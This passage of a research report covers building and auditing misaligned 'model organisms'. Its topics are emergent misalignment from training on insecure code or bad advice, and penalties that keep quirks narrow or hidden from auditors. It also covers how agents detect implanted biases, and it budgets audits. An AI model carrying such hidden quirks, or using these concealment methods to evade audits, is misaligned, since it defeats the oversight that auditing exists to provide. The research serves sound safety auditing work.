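| Recipe | Medical accuracy | Naturalness of reasoning | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.74, 0.89, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.94 |
| Supervised, with chat data | 0.71, 0.86, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.76, 0.79 | 0.86, 0.89, 0.94 |
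| DPO | 0.88, 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 |
| DPO, with chat data | 0.94, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 |
| DPO, scaled back | 0.92, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 |

Most of the improvement comes from using DPO instead of supervised training. Scaling the adapters back adds about a point or less, but it also produces more usable organisms. Only 105 of the 288 trained adapters showed their bias reliably enough to be usable. Scaling the DPO adapters gave another 315 candidates without any training, and 58 of those passed. These are weaker copies of existing organisms, so they add no new quirks, but they could help a builder match quirk strength across recipes.

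The researchers trained the clinical organisms with DPO plus a supervised loss on the preferred answer, because ordinary DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities and can make both answers less likely. Without the supervised loss, the race bias appeared in 17% of answers instead of 65%, and 70% of responses contained no readable answer.

DPO may do less damage because it penalizes the model for moving away from its base model. To test this, they added a similar penalty to supervised training. More organisms learned the bias, but none of the damage scores improved by more than the noise, so it is still unclear why DPO does less damage.

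### Whether to mix in chat data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the quirk. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another need for it.

The main evidence is that adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons on the clinical suite. The organisms picked up the style of the added text. With one dataset, 11.1% of their math solutions contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. With another, the solutions were half as long. Adapters trained on chat data alone had similar scores, so the chat data itself caused these changes. The activations of the unmixed organisms were already almost free of traces, so there was almost nothing for mixing to remove.

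The Pando organisms show a similar pattern. Zhong and colleagues made some of them with one part general data, either instruction data or web text, to four parts car data. Wang and colleagues tested three organisms with each mixture. Chat quality averaged 79% of the base model's with instruction data and 63% with web text, compared with 88% for unmixed organisms of the same depths.

Mixing sometimes removes traces. Among the Lottery organisms trained on documents, mixing cut the share of quirk-related words from 4.6% to 0.3% for the Italian food quirk. For the cake quirk, though, the share was 22.5% without mixing and 25.2% with it.

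The two recommendations address different problems: traces in the activations and changes in the organism's prose. A builder can test for traces first and double the training data only if there are any. The style of any added text matters. Having the base model write the chat answers might preserve the organism's style, but this is untested.

### Are natural organisms easier or harder to read?

Wang and colleagues also reran two of the Lottery's white-box tools on 19 of its OLMo organisms, and found that less damaged organisms tended to be easier to read with the logit lens. The rank correlation between logit-lens readability and MMLU score was 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for naturalness of reasoning. *The Model Organism Lottery* seems to report the opposite, since its distilled organisms and those trained more realistically were often harder to read.

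The findings don't conflict, because they come from different measurements. The Lottery's main results come from subtracting an earlier checkpoint's activations from the organism's. The three correlations appear only when the logit lens is applied directly to the organism's activations. With subtraction, the logit lens showed no significant correlation, and the activation oracle showed none with or without subtraction.

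Subtraction flipped the ranking of the submarine organisms. The organism from the rerun DPO stage was the hardest to read with subtraction but scored highest of the five without it, at 0.00087, compared with 0.00016 for those trained on transcripts. All of these probabilities are tiny, and the words counted as related to submarines included "rail" and "ships".

The papers also define "natural" differently. *The Model Organism Lottery* uses it to mean a realistic training history, whereas Wang and colleagues measure how closely the finished organism resembles its base model. Their correlation mostly reflects the difference between DPO and supervised training, because the DPO organisms kept more of their abilities and were easier to read directly. The sample also left out the distilled organisms, which were the hardest of all for the Lottery's tools.

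On the clinical suite, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about race-bias organisms with better medical accuracy (0.49) but less about gender-bias organisms with better chat quality (−0.40). The researchers had an investigator agent audit all 163 usable organisms. Of the 60 correlations between damage scores and the agent's success, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The agent's success without white-box tools correlated much more strongly with whether an organism's reasoning mentioned the bias (0.79).

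Pando shows that such correlations can mislead. Agents tended to do better on the less damaged organisms because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage during training. Even the agent that got no tool and saw only ten correct decisions, which damage to the organism couldn't have affected, did better on them. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for how simple each rule was, the correlations disappeared.

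Comparing each organism before and after DPO avoids that problem because the rule stays the same. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. On one of them, accuracy rose from 56% to 76% because the car's brand, which mattered to the decision, now stood out. Damage may therefore explain part of Pando's poor result for the logit lens. Of the other tools, only circuit tracing showed a significant link with recovery, and that link depended on a few organisms.

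### Is it the recipe, the adapter or the size?

Retraining Pando changed the recipe but kept the same adapter and base model. It recovered about three fifths of the lost chat quality and three quarters of the lost naturalness, so at least that much of the damage came from the recipe. The rest could have come from the adapter, the small base model, the task or DPO itself.

Results from the Lottery organisms suggest that neither adapters nor small size is the main cause. These organisms have no adapters, yet the ones trained on transcripts mixed with chat data kept only 71% to 78% of their base model's chat score. Those trained with unmixed DPO on the same 1-billion-parameter model kept 97% to 99%.

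Larger organisms have problems too. Tan and others at Arcadia Alignment tested the organisms in AuditBench, others trained on narrowly harmful data, and adapters that give a model a character, such as a poetic one. Most did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions considerably less well than their base models, and almost all had less consistent preferences. Training on harmful data made preferences less consistent at every model size, though the drop was smaller in weaker models, whose preferences were less consistent to begin with.

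It is unclear how badly AuditBench is affected. The three 70-billion-parameter organisms that its creators checked had lost little of their ability to follow instructions. Arcadia Alignment also found that a 14-billion-parameter organism used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the base model. One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had deliberately trained these organisms in a format without reasoning. If so, this fault also came from the training recipe.

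Some organisms leak their training data. Arcadia Alignment sampled 18,584 completions from the 14-billion-parameter organisms trained on documents, leaving out the system prompt that assigns them the PRISM-4 role. The organisms mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of the completions. In a sample of those, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of the unrelated ones also described the quirk. Roughly 3% of all completions therefore revealed the quirk in response to an unrelated prompt, so an agent could often find it by generating and reading a hundred completions.

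Independent researchers replied that they had found similar leaks in many other public organisms. Their method ranks an organism's completions by how much more likely the organism is to produce them than a trusted reference model is. An agent with this tool identified the quirk in an average of 73% of AuditBench audits, and in nearly all audits of organisms trained on documents. The method wouldn't work on a bias that arose by accident, because there would be no such documents to leak.

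To tell how much of the damage comes from the adapter and how much from the recipe, someone would have to train the same organisms with and without adapters. Full fine-tuning takes about one and a half times as much computation as training an adapter, or around $1.50 for a Pando organism trained the original way. Retraining 20 of them would cost about $30, plus the cost of the learning-rate search and the damage tests.

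## Emergent misalignment organisms, from half a billion parameters up

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. In the original case, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began recommending violence and calling for human eradication in conversations unrelated to code.

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with adapters of many ranks, with full fine-tuning, and in models from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so it is a good test of whether a cheap organism has the same quirk as an expensive one. Whether it does depends heavily on the training data. Training on bad advice misaligns models of nearly every size, at high and low rank, while training on insecure code has little effect on most small models.

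### Bad advice instead of insecure code

The first open organisms of this kind were poor. An adapter trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B give misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance. GPT-4o wrote the data, which paired harmless questions with subtly harmful answers. The researchers trained nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and asked each one eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

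All nine models became misaligned on all three datasets. In the best organisms, about 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent.

| Base model | Training | Data | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Adapter | Bad advice | Up to 9% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Full fine-tuning, three passes | Bad advice | Up to 10% | Over 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | One rank-1 adapter | Sports, medical, financial | 9.5%, 16%, 21.5% | Over 99.5% |
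| Qwen2.5 14B | Full fine-tuning, one pass | Bad advice | Up to 36% | Over 98% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Adapter | Bad advice | 18–39% | Over 99% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Adapter | Insecure code | 6% | 67% |

Larger models tended to be slightly more misaligned and more coherent, though the Gemma models were less affected than the others at every size. The misbehavior was broad. Of the misaligned answers from the organism trained on extreme sports, 90% weren't about sport.

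The rank-1 organism's adapter changes a single matrix in layer 24 of 48, so it has about 19,000 parameters and takes up 38 kilobytes. This was enough to produce misalignment, but the researchers had to raise the learning rate and the adapter's scale, and the effect was still weaker than with full fine-tuning.

### Reported training times

In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported training times of a few minutes to an hour on one GPU for models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used an H100 for adapters and an H200, which has 140 GB of memory, for full fine-tuning. At $4 per H100-hour, the slowest adapter costs about $4 to train.

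Full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model would need about 224 GB at the 16 bytes per parameter assumed earlier, so they must have used less memory per parameter, perhaps with a lower-precision optimizer. A builder with one H200 may therefore be able to fully fine-tune larger organisms than the earlier memory table suggests.

The difference in hardware is much larger at 32 billion parameters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters on a single GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer, but needed eight H100s to fully fine-tune the same model.

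Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, report that training each rank-32 adapter on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200. That is $1.33 to $5 at the H100 price. By the arithmetic used earlier in this report, one pass through 4,100 examples of 500 tokens should take a 14-billion-parameter model only about five minutes. Real runs can evidently take several times as long, because of extra passes, idle hardware or both. Training 36 organisms, one for each of their 12 datasets on each of three base models, would still cost at most $180.

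Checking the organisms can easily cost more than training them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained 104 adapters for a benchmark called EMERGE and tested each on up to 3,202 prompts, with ten answers to every free-form prompt. That could come to 3.3 million answers, each graded by two judge models. Even at 0.02 cents per answer, one judge would cost about $670, while training 104 adapters at a few dollars each would cost a few hundred dollars.

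### Does a low rank cause the misalignment?

Cundy (2025), at the research organization FAR.AI, proposed in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that adapters themselves cause emergent misalignment. A low-rank adapter has little room to build a new skill such as writing insecure code, so training may more easily strengthen a character already in the model, one that would write such code and also behave badly elsewhere. If so, organisms made with adapters would be poor stand-ins for fully fine-tuned models.

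On this account, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks. An adapter of very low rank would learn too little to matter, and one of very high rank would have enough capacity to learn the skill without the misalignment. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. As predicted, misalignment peaked near rank 50.

But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, where the explanation predicts almost none. Models that learned the task better often answered in code, which the judge marked as incoherent, so some of the decline at high ranks could come from the scoring. Cundy didn't have enough memory to run full fine-tuning, the most direct test of the explanation.

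Drake and Eberstadt did run that test. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, with these results for adapters of different ranks:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

In the main comparison, models trained with rank-32 adapters gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for fully fine-tuned models. The difference held across four seeds. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes over the data never raised the rate for full fine-tuning above 1.6%, even counting only coherent prose.

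Misalignment fell at high ranks in both experiments, but the results at low ranks conflict. Cundy found little misalignment there, while Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank 1. The experiments used different versions of the base model and different prompt formats, and Drake and Eberstadt trained only one adapter per rank, so it is still unclear how misalignment varies with rank at the low end.

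Misalignment doesn't require a low-rank constraint, since full fine-tuning on bad advice also causes it. Turner and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers up to 36% of the time after this training. Drake and Eberstadt got about 22% at 32 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion with bad medical advice, compared with about 1% at 32 billion with good medical advice. Insecure code doesn't always need the constraint to cause misalignment either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that full fine-tuning on insecure code through OpenAI's service lowered alignment in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

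Drake and Eberstadt suggest that giving bad advice is close to general misbehavior, so a model that learns to do it also learns to misbehave more generally, whatever the training method. In their account, writing insecure code is further from general misbehavior, and a model with enough capacity can learn to do it without misbehaving more generally. They think this distance varies between models, which could explain GPT-4o's behavior, though they can't measure the distance in that model.

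The training method also changes the organism's internals. Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and compared it with the direction in which training on insecure code moved the model. The cosine between the two was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. An agent that learned from adapter organisms to look for movement in the misaligned direction could therefore miss a fully fine-tuned model that had learned to write insecure code.

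### Insecure code across twelve open models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code for 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. For each model they trained a second adapter on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general. The models completed each of 240 sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase in misalignment.

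| Base model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | — |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
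| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |

Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both seeds, while three other models did so with one. When GPT-4o is included, at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and the effect is 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that consistent misalignment may require more than about 200 billion parameters.

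That threshold is uncertain. A shift of about one point was significant in Qwen3-235B but not in the first Llama-3.1-70B run, so the test could miss real effects in noisier models. Schreiber and Goldstein also acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could account for most of the correlation.

The threshold does not apply to other data either. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, including the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Medical advice overlaps with the benchmark's questions about harm and safety, which may explain part of the difference from code.

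Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size in eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a rank-32 adapter on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination. If a behavior's rate rises from *r* to *r*′, its score is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. The table averages the scores over behaviors and datasets.

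| Base model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Even within a family, the larger model wasn't clearly more affected. The two Gemma 3 models were statistically tied, and Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B. Each combination had only one seed, and Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points of general ability, so part of its high score may come from that damage. Still, the choice of base model evidently matters more than size in this range.

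Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any dataset, although its adapters had trained normally. Domingues and colleagues suspect its architecture is the reason. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapters did not modify the part that replaces it in the other 48. The learning rate, which was the same for every model, may also have been too low for this one. Thinking Machines Lab offers this model for adapter training, so a builder might choose it, and would be wise to test one organism before paying for a hundred.

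### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment from insecure code results from overtraining. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one. With DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40, when the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. The average across the seven runs that ended in misalignment was also 93%.

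"Overtrained" is relative here, since the whole run was a single pass through 5,400 examples. The overtraining account also works poorly for bad advice. With medical data, misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the improvement in training loss, and no model could reach 90% of the improvement without becoming misaligned.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose steadily as training loss fell. They tried five learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, hoping one would lead to a narrower solution. None gave meaningfully better alignment at the same or lower loss.

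More training isn't always enough to cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the model learned to write insecure code, but no more than 0.75% of its answers were misaligned at any checkpoint.

Saving checkpoints from one training run on a large model could give a builder two organisms, an early one that only writes insecure code and a later one that also misbehaves elsewhere. The only added costs would be storage and checking. However, the early organism may not be as narrow as it looks. Under system prompts that encouraged bad behavior, the early version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code version. An answer key that called the early version harmless outside coding would therefore be partly wrong.

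### Why a narrow quirk spreads

Keeping a quirk narrow can be harder than training it in. In their July 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

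The model still became broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects diluted the bad medical advice to only a sixth of the data. At a twelfth, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Directly penalizing changes in the model's predictions on other subjects, using a penalty based on KL divergence, worked. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Goel and colleagues used a similar penalty to hide their topic organisms' quirks behind a code.

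The penalty adds computation because each penalized token needs a forward pass through the base model as well as the usual adapter training. For a model with *P* parameters, that takes about 6*P* operations per token instead of 4*P*. With equal amounts of quirk data and penalty data, training takes about two and a half times as much computation as it would without the penalty, but still costs only a few dollars at this size.

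The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions. At every adapter rank they tried, the general solution reached a lower training loss with smaller weight changes. It was also more stable. To test this, they replaced each adapter matrix *x* with

*x*′ = √(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*,

where *y* is random noise orthogonal to *x*, and ε sets how much noise to add. The narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned again.

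One of the researchers offered a tentative explanation in the comments. A narrow model has to recognize medical questions before giving bad advice, and the training loss heavily penalizes occasional failures to recognize them. A model that gives bad answers to everything avoids that penalty. A commenter doubted this, since language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. It is still unclear why models learn general misbehavior so easily.

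If the penalty is too weak, misalignment can be hidden. Some organisms gave no misaligned answers at first, then became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the adapter. Scaling requires no further training, so it would be an easy way to check any quirk that is supposed to be narrow.

Drake and Eberstadt tested an almost free remedy, which was to tell the model during training that the insecure code was a legitimate security exercise. With a rank-32 adapter, this cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to none, but the model also wrote insecure code less often (9.7% instead of 27.8%). Another remedy, pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, raised misalignment from 24% to 50%.

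An answer key should also include how misbehavior spreads across tasks and subjects. Askin and colleagues trained organisms on bad answers in three subjects and four kinds of task, including tutoring and summarizing. Misbehavior carried over more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. An organism trained on bad medical tutoring should therefore be expected to misbehave more when tutoring in other subjects than when doing other medical tasks.

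A single misalignment rate also misses differences in how organisms misbehave. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of organisms with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, scores for at least one kind of misbehavior differed by more than 0.20.

Surface features of the data, such as answer length, can also distort comparisons. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B at ranks 1 and 32. Good financial advice seemed to reverse it within 40 examples and to protect the model against further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. A harmless control for an organism should therefore match the length of the harmful answers.

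### Which results held at larger scale

The effect of bad advice was the most consistent finding. It appeared with adapters at sizes from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, and with full fine-tuning at 7 to 32 billion. For studying broad misbehavior itself, a 14-billion-parameter organism that costs a few dollars is a reasonable substitute for a larger one, if its base model responds to the training. Larger models were more affected in two of the comparisons but not in EMERGE, so that tendency is less dependable.

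Tests on models of 4 to 20 billion parameters suggested that training on insecure code was almost harmless, but it did misalign larger models. Besides the GPT models, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found lower alignment in Qwen3-235B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 after training with rank-32 adapters.

The effect of rank didn't carry over between model sizes either. On Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Drake and Eberstadt found at most about 2% misalignment from training on insecure code at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. An inexpensive pilot at those sizes would have suggested that rank doesn't matter, but the 32-billion-parameter model behaved quite differently at rank 1 and rank 64. None of these studies fully fine-tuned an open model of 70 billion parameters or more, so it's unknown whether the difference persists at that scale.

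## Dividing a budget between more organisms and larger ones

Researchers have split their budgets between number and size in very different ways, as this table of the main suites shows.

| Suite | Organisms | Base model | Method | Variety of quirks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 70 billion, with copies at 14 billion | Rank-64 adapters | 14 quirks, four recipes each | Testing investigator agents and their tools |
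| Diff Interpretation Tuning, by Goel and colleagues | 41,520 | 1 to 8 billion | Rank-1 and rank-8 adapters | Two kinds, with thousands of topics or headlines in each | Teaching an adapter to name what a model learned |
| Introspection adapters, by Shenoy and colleagues | 682 | 70 billion, with 520 more at 14 billion | Adapters | Eight categories | Teaching an adapter to report quirks |
| *The Model Organism Lottery* | 61, plus 96 distilled | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | Three quirks, seven recipes each | Testing white-box tools |
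| Pando, by Zhong and colleagues | 720 | 2.6 billion | Rank-8 adapters | One kind, in three scenarios | Testing white-box tools |
| Clinical suite, by Wang and colleagues | 163 usable | 8 billion | Adapters | Three biases | Comparing recipes and testing an agent |
| EMERGE, by Domingues and colleagues | 104 | 4 to 70 billion | Rank-32 adapters | 13 harmful datasets | Measuring how misbehavior spreads |

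Across the suites, the training recipe can change the result a great deal even when the quirk stays the same, and an auditor trained on one kind of quirk learns little about other kinds.

Studies differ on how much model size matters. Performance at naming a hidden topic stopped improving at about 4 billion parameters, while performance at reporting more varied quirks was still improving at 14 billion. Training on insecure code reliably misaligned only the largest models, but EMERGE found no clear relation with size. One possible explanation is that simple behaviors stop improving at smaller model sizes than complicated ones do.

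None of these projects compared many small organisms with a few large ones at the same budget. The choice therefore has to rest on arithmetic and on evidence from agents trained for other tasks.

### How many audits to run on each organism

Suppose a researcher wants to measure an agent's average success rate. The budget *B* pays for *n* organisms that cost *c* each, and for *m* audits of each organism at a cost of *a* per audit:

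*B* = *n*(*c* + *ma*)

Chance affects the measured average in two ways. Some organisms are harder than others, so their success rates vary. The agent can also succeed in one audit of an organism and fail in the next. If we call these the between-organism and within-organism variances, the variance of the average is

(between + within / *m*) / *n*

More audits shrink only the second term, while more organisms shrink both. Replacing *n* with *B* / (*c* + *ma*) gives

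(between + within / *m*)(*c* + *ma*) / *B*

When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on *m*. One is between × *ma*, which grows with *m*, and the other is within × *c* / *m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of audits per organism is

*m* = √((*c* / *a*) × (within / between))

The formula doesn't include the size of the budget, so a researcher with ten times as much money should make ten times as many organisms and audit each one as often as before.

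Suppose *c* is $200, *a* is $0.50, the within-organism variance is 0.13 and the between-organism variance is 0.10. The best *m* is then √(400 × 1.3), or about 23. The two costs are close to the estimates for AuditBench. For audits that either succeed or fail, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate. The total of 0.23 fits a success rate of about 36%, but the split between 0.13 and 0.10 is a guess.

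With $10,000, these inputs give the following results:

| Audits per organism | Organisms | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.8 points |
| 4 | 50 | 5.2 points |
| 23 | 47 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 40 | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 25 | 6.3 points |

Any number of audits from about 10 to 100 works nearly as well as 23, so the researcher doesn't need to know the variances precisely. About 95% of the money goes to making organisms.

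The best number of audits per organism would fall to one or two if an organism cost $1, as Pando's do, and an audit still cost 50 cents. It would also fall if Fabien Roger is right that a technique usually scores near 0% or near 100% on a given organism, because most of the variance would then be between organisms. With success rates of 5% or 95% and the same overall average, the best number falls from 23 to about 10.

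Testing several tools on the same organisms also lowers the number of audits per setup, because it spreads the cost of making the organisms across the tools. With 13 setups, the formula gives about 6 audits per setup, while Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16.

That calculation is for estimating how well each tool does. Comparing two tools depends on how much the gap between them varies across organisms, which can be a lot. When the AuditBench agent could read transcripts from Petri, the tool that runs scripted test conversations, it found the Defer-To-Users quirk in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. On Animal Welfare, the agent's successes fell from 60 to 37 with the same tool. A researcher who had tested only one of those quirks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, however many audits they ran.

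The same reasoning shows how many versions of each quirk to make. Let *g* be the cost of a quirk's dataset and *t* the cost of training and checking one organism on it. The best number of versions per quirk is

√((*g* / *t*) × (variance between versions / variance between quirks))

If $180 of the $200 goes to data and $20 to training and checking, and each source contributes half of the between-organism variance, this gives three versions per quirk. Each version should then get about ten audits. Because data costs the most, reusing a dataset is worthwhile up to a point, but a tenth version of the same quirk would add very little.

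Shorter audits can also save money. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues found that the tools ranked the same whether the agent saw 3 or 50 of the organism's decisions. This may not hold for open-ended audits, where the agent needs time to find the right question.

### Mixing small and large organisms

A researcher who cares about large organisms can still use small ones to make the estimate more precise. Engineers use a similar method, called multi-fidelity estimation, when an accurate simulation is slow and a rough one is fast. According to *Modern Monte Carlo Methods for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (2020), Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger worked out in 2016 how to divide runs among such simulations, based on how accurate each one is and how much compute it takes.

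With two sizes of organism, it works like this:

1. Plant a set of quirks in both the large and the small base model, and audit every organism.
2. Plant further quirks in the small model only, and audit those organisms too.
3. Compare the agent's success on the paired small organisms with its success on all the small ones.
4. Use the difference to correct the result for the large organisms.

For example, if the agent succeeds on 50% of the paired small organisms but only 40% of all the small ones, the paired quirks were probably easier than usual. The estimate for the large model should then come down. In symbols, it is

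*L* + β(*S*(all) − *S*(paired))

where *L* is the average on the large organisms and each *S* is an average on small ones. The best β is the correlation *r* between paired results, multiplied by the standard deviation of the large organisms' results and divided by that of the small ones.

Let *w* be the cost of a large organism divided by the cost of a small one, including audits, and let *k* be the number of small organisms per large one, counting its partner. The variance is proportional to (1 − *r*²) + *r*²/*k* for each large organism, and the cost is proportional to 1 + *k*/*w*. Their product is smallest at

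*k* = √(*wr*² / (1 − *r*²))

Compared with spending the whole budget on large organisms, the variance is then multiplied by

(√(1 − *r*²) + *r*/√*w*)²

Suppose a large organism costs 20 times as much as a small one (*w* = 20). If *r* is 0.9, the researcher should make about 9 small organisms per large one, which cuts the variance by about 59%. If *r* is 0.5, the best number is about 2.6, and the variance falls by only about 4%. The mixture only helps if *r* is greater than 2√*w* / (*w* + 1), which is 0.43 in this example.

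AuditBench's recipe would give a cost ratio much lower than 20. Moving one of its organisms from 70 billion parameters to 14 billion saves about $8 in training and 11 cents per audit. With 23 audits, the total cost falls only from roughly $211 to $201, because each new quirk needs the same data and the same agent whatever the base model. At a ratio of 1.05, small organisms would help only if *r* were above 0.999.

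The cost ratio between large and small organisms is much larger when training is expensive. By the earlier estimates, rerunning a developer's preference-training stage costs $64 on a 1-billion-parameter model and about $4,000 on a 70-billion-parameter one. With $150 for data and checking, plus the cost of the audits, the totals are roughly $220 and $4,160, a ratio of about 19. A researcher who wanted realistically trained large organisms could afford only a few, and could add cheap ones to make up for the small number.

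The cheap organisms can also be the same size as the expensive ones. An ordinary adapter on the same 70-billion-parameter model would cost around $200, including its data and audits, so the cost ratio would again be about 20. The two organisms in a pair would then differ in training method instead of size. Nobody has measured which kind of pair has the higher correlation.

### What it would take to measure the correlation

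Estimating the correlation *r* requires planting the same quirks in both a small and a large base model. A researcher would run the same agent on both organisms in each pair, measure its success rate on each, and correlate the rates across quirks. A high *r* would mean that quirks hard to find in the small model are also hard to find in the large one.

AuditBench's Llama and Qwen sets already include most of the organisms needed for this, but Sheshadri and colleagues published audit results only for Llama. At the prices used for AuditBench, auditing each of the 56 Qwen organisms 16 times with one tool setup would cost about $350.

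The result would be imprecise, because the suite has only 14 independent quirks. If the correlation came out at 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.90. Within that range, small organisms could either waste money or save more than half of it. Fifty quirks would narrow the interval to about 0.52 to 0.82. The two base models also come from different developers, so a low correlation wouldn't necessarily be due to size. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B would make a better pair.

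Random variation between audits also lowers the correlation. With the illustrative variances, two organisms of exactly equal difficulty would show a correlation of only about 0.92 with 16 audits of each, and about 0.43 with one audit of each. Repeated audits therefore matter more for this use than for estimating a simple average.

The correlation *r* could be low for white-box tools, because in *The Model Organism Lottery* the ranking of training methods changed between two base models of about the same size. But three quirks are too few to estimate *r*, and the result may not apply to agents that only converse with the model.

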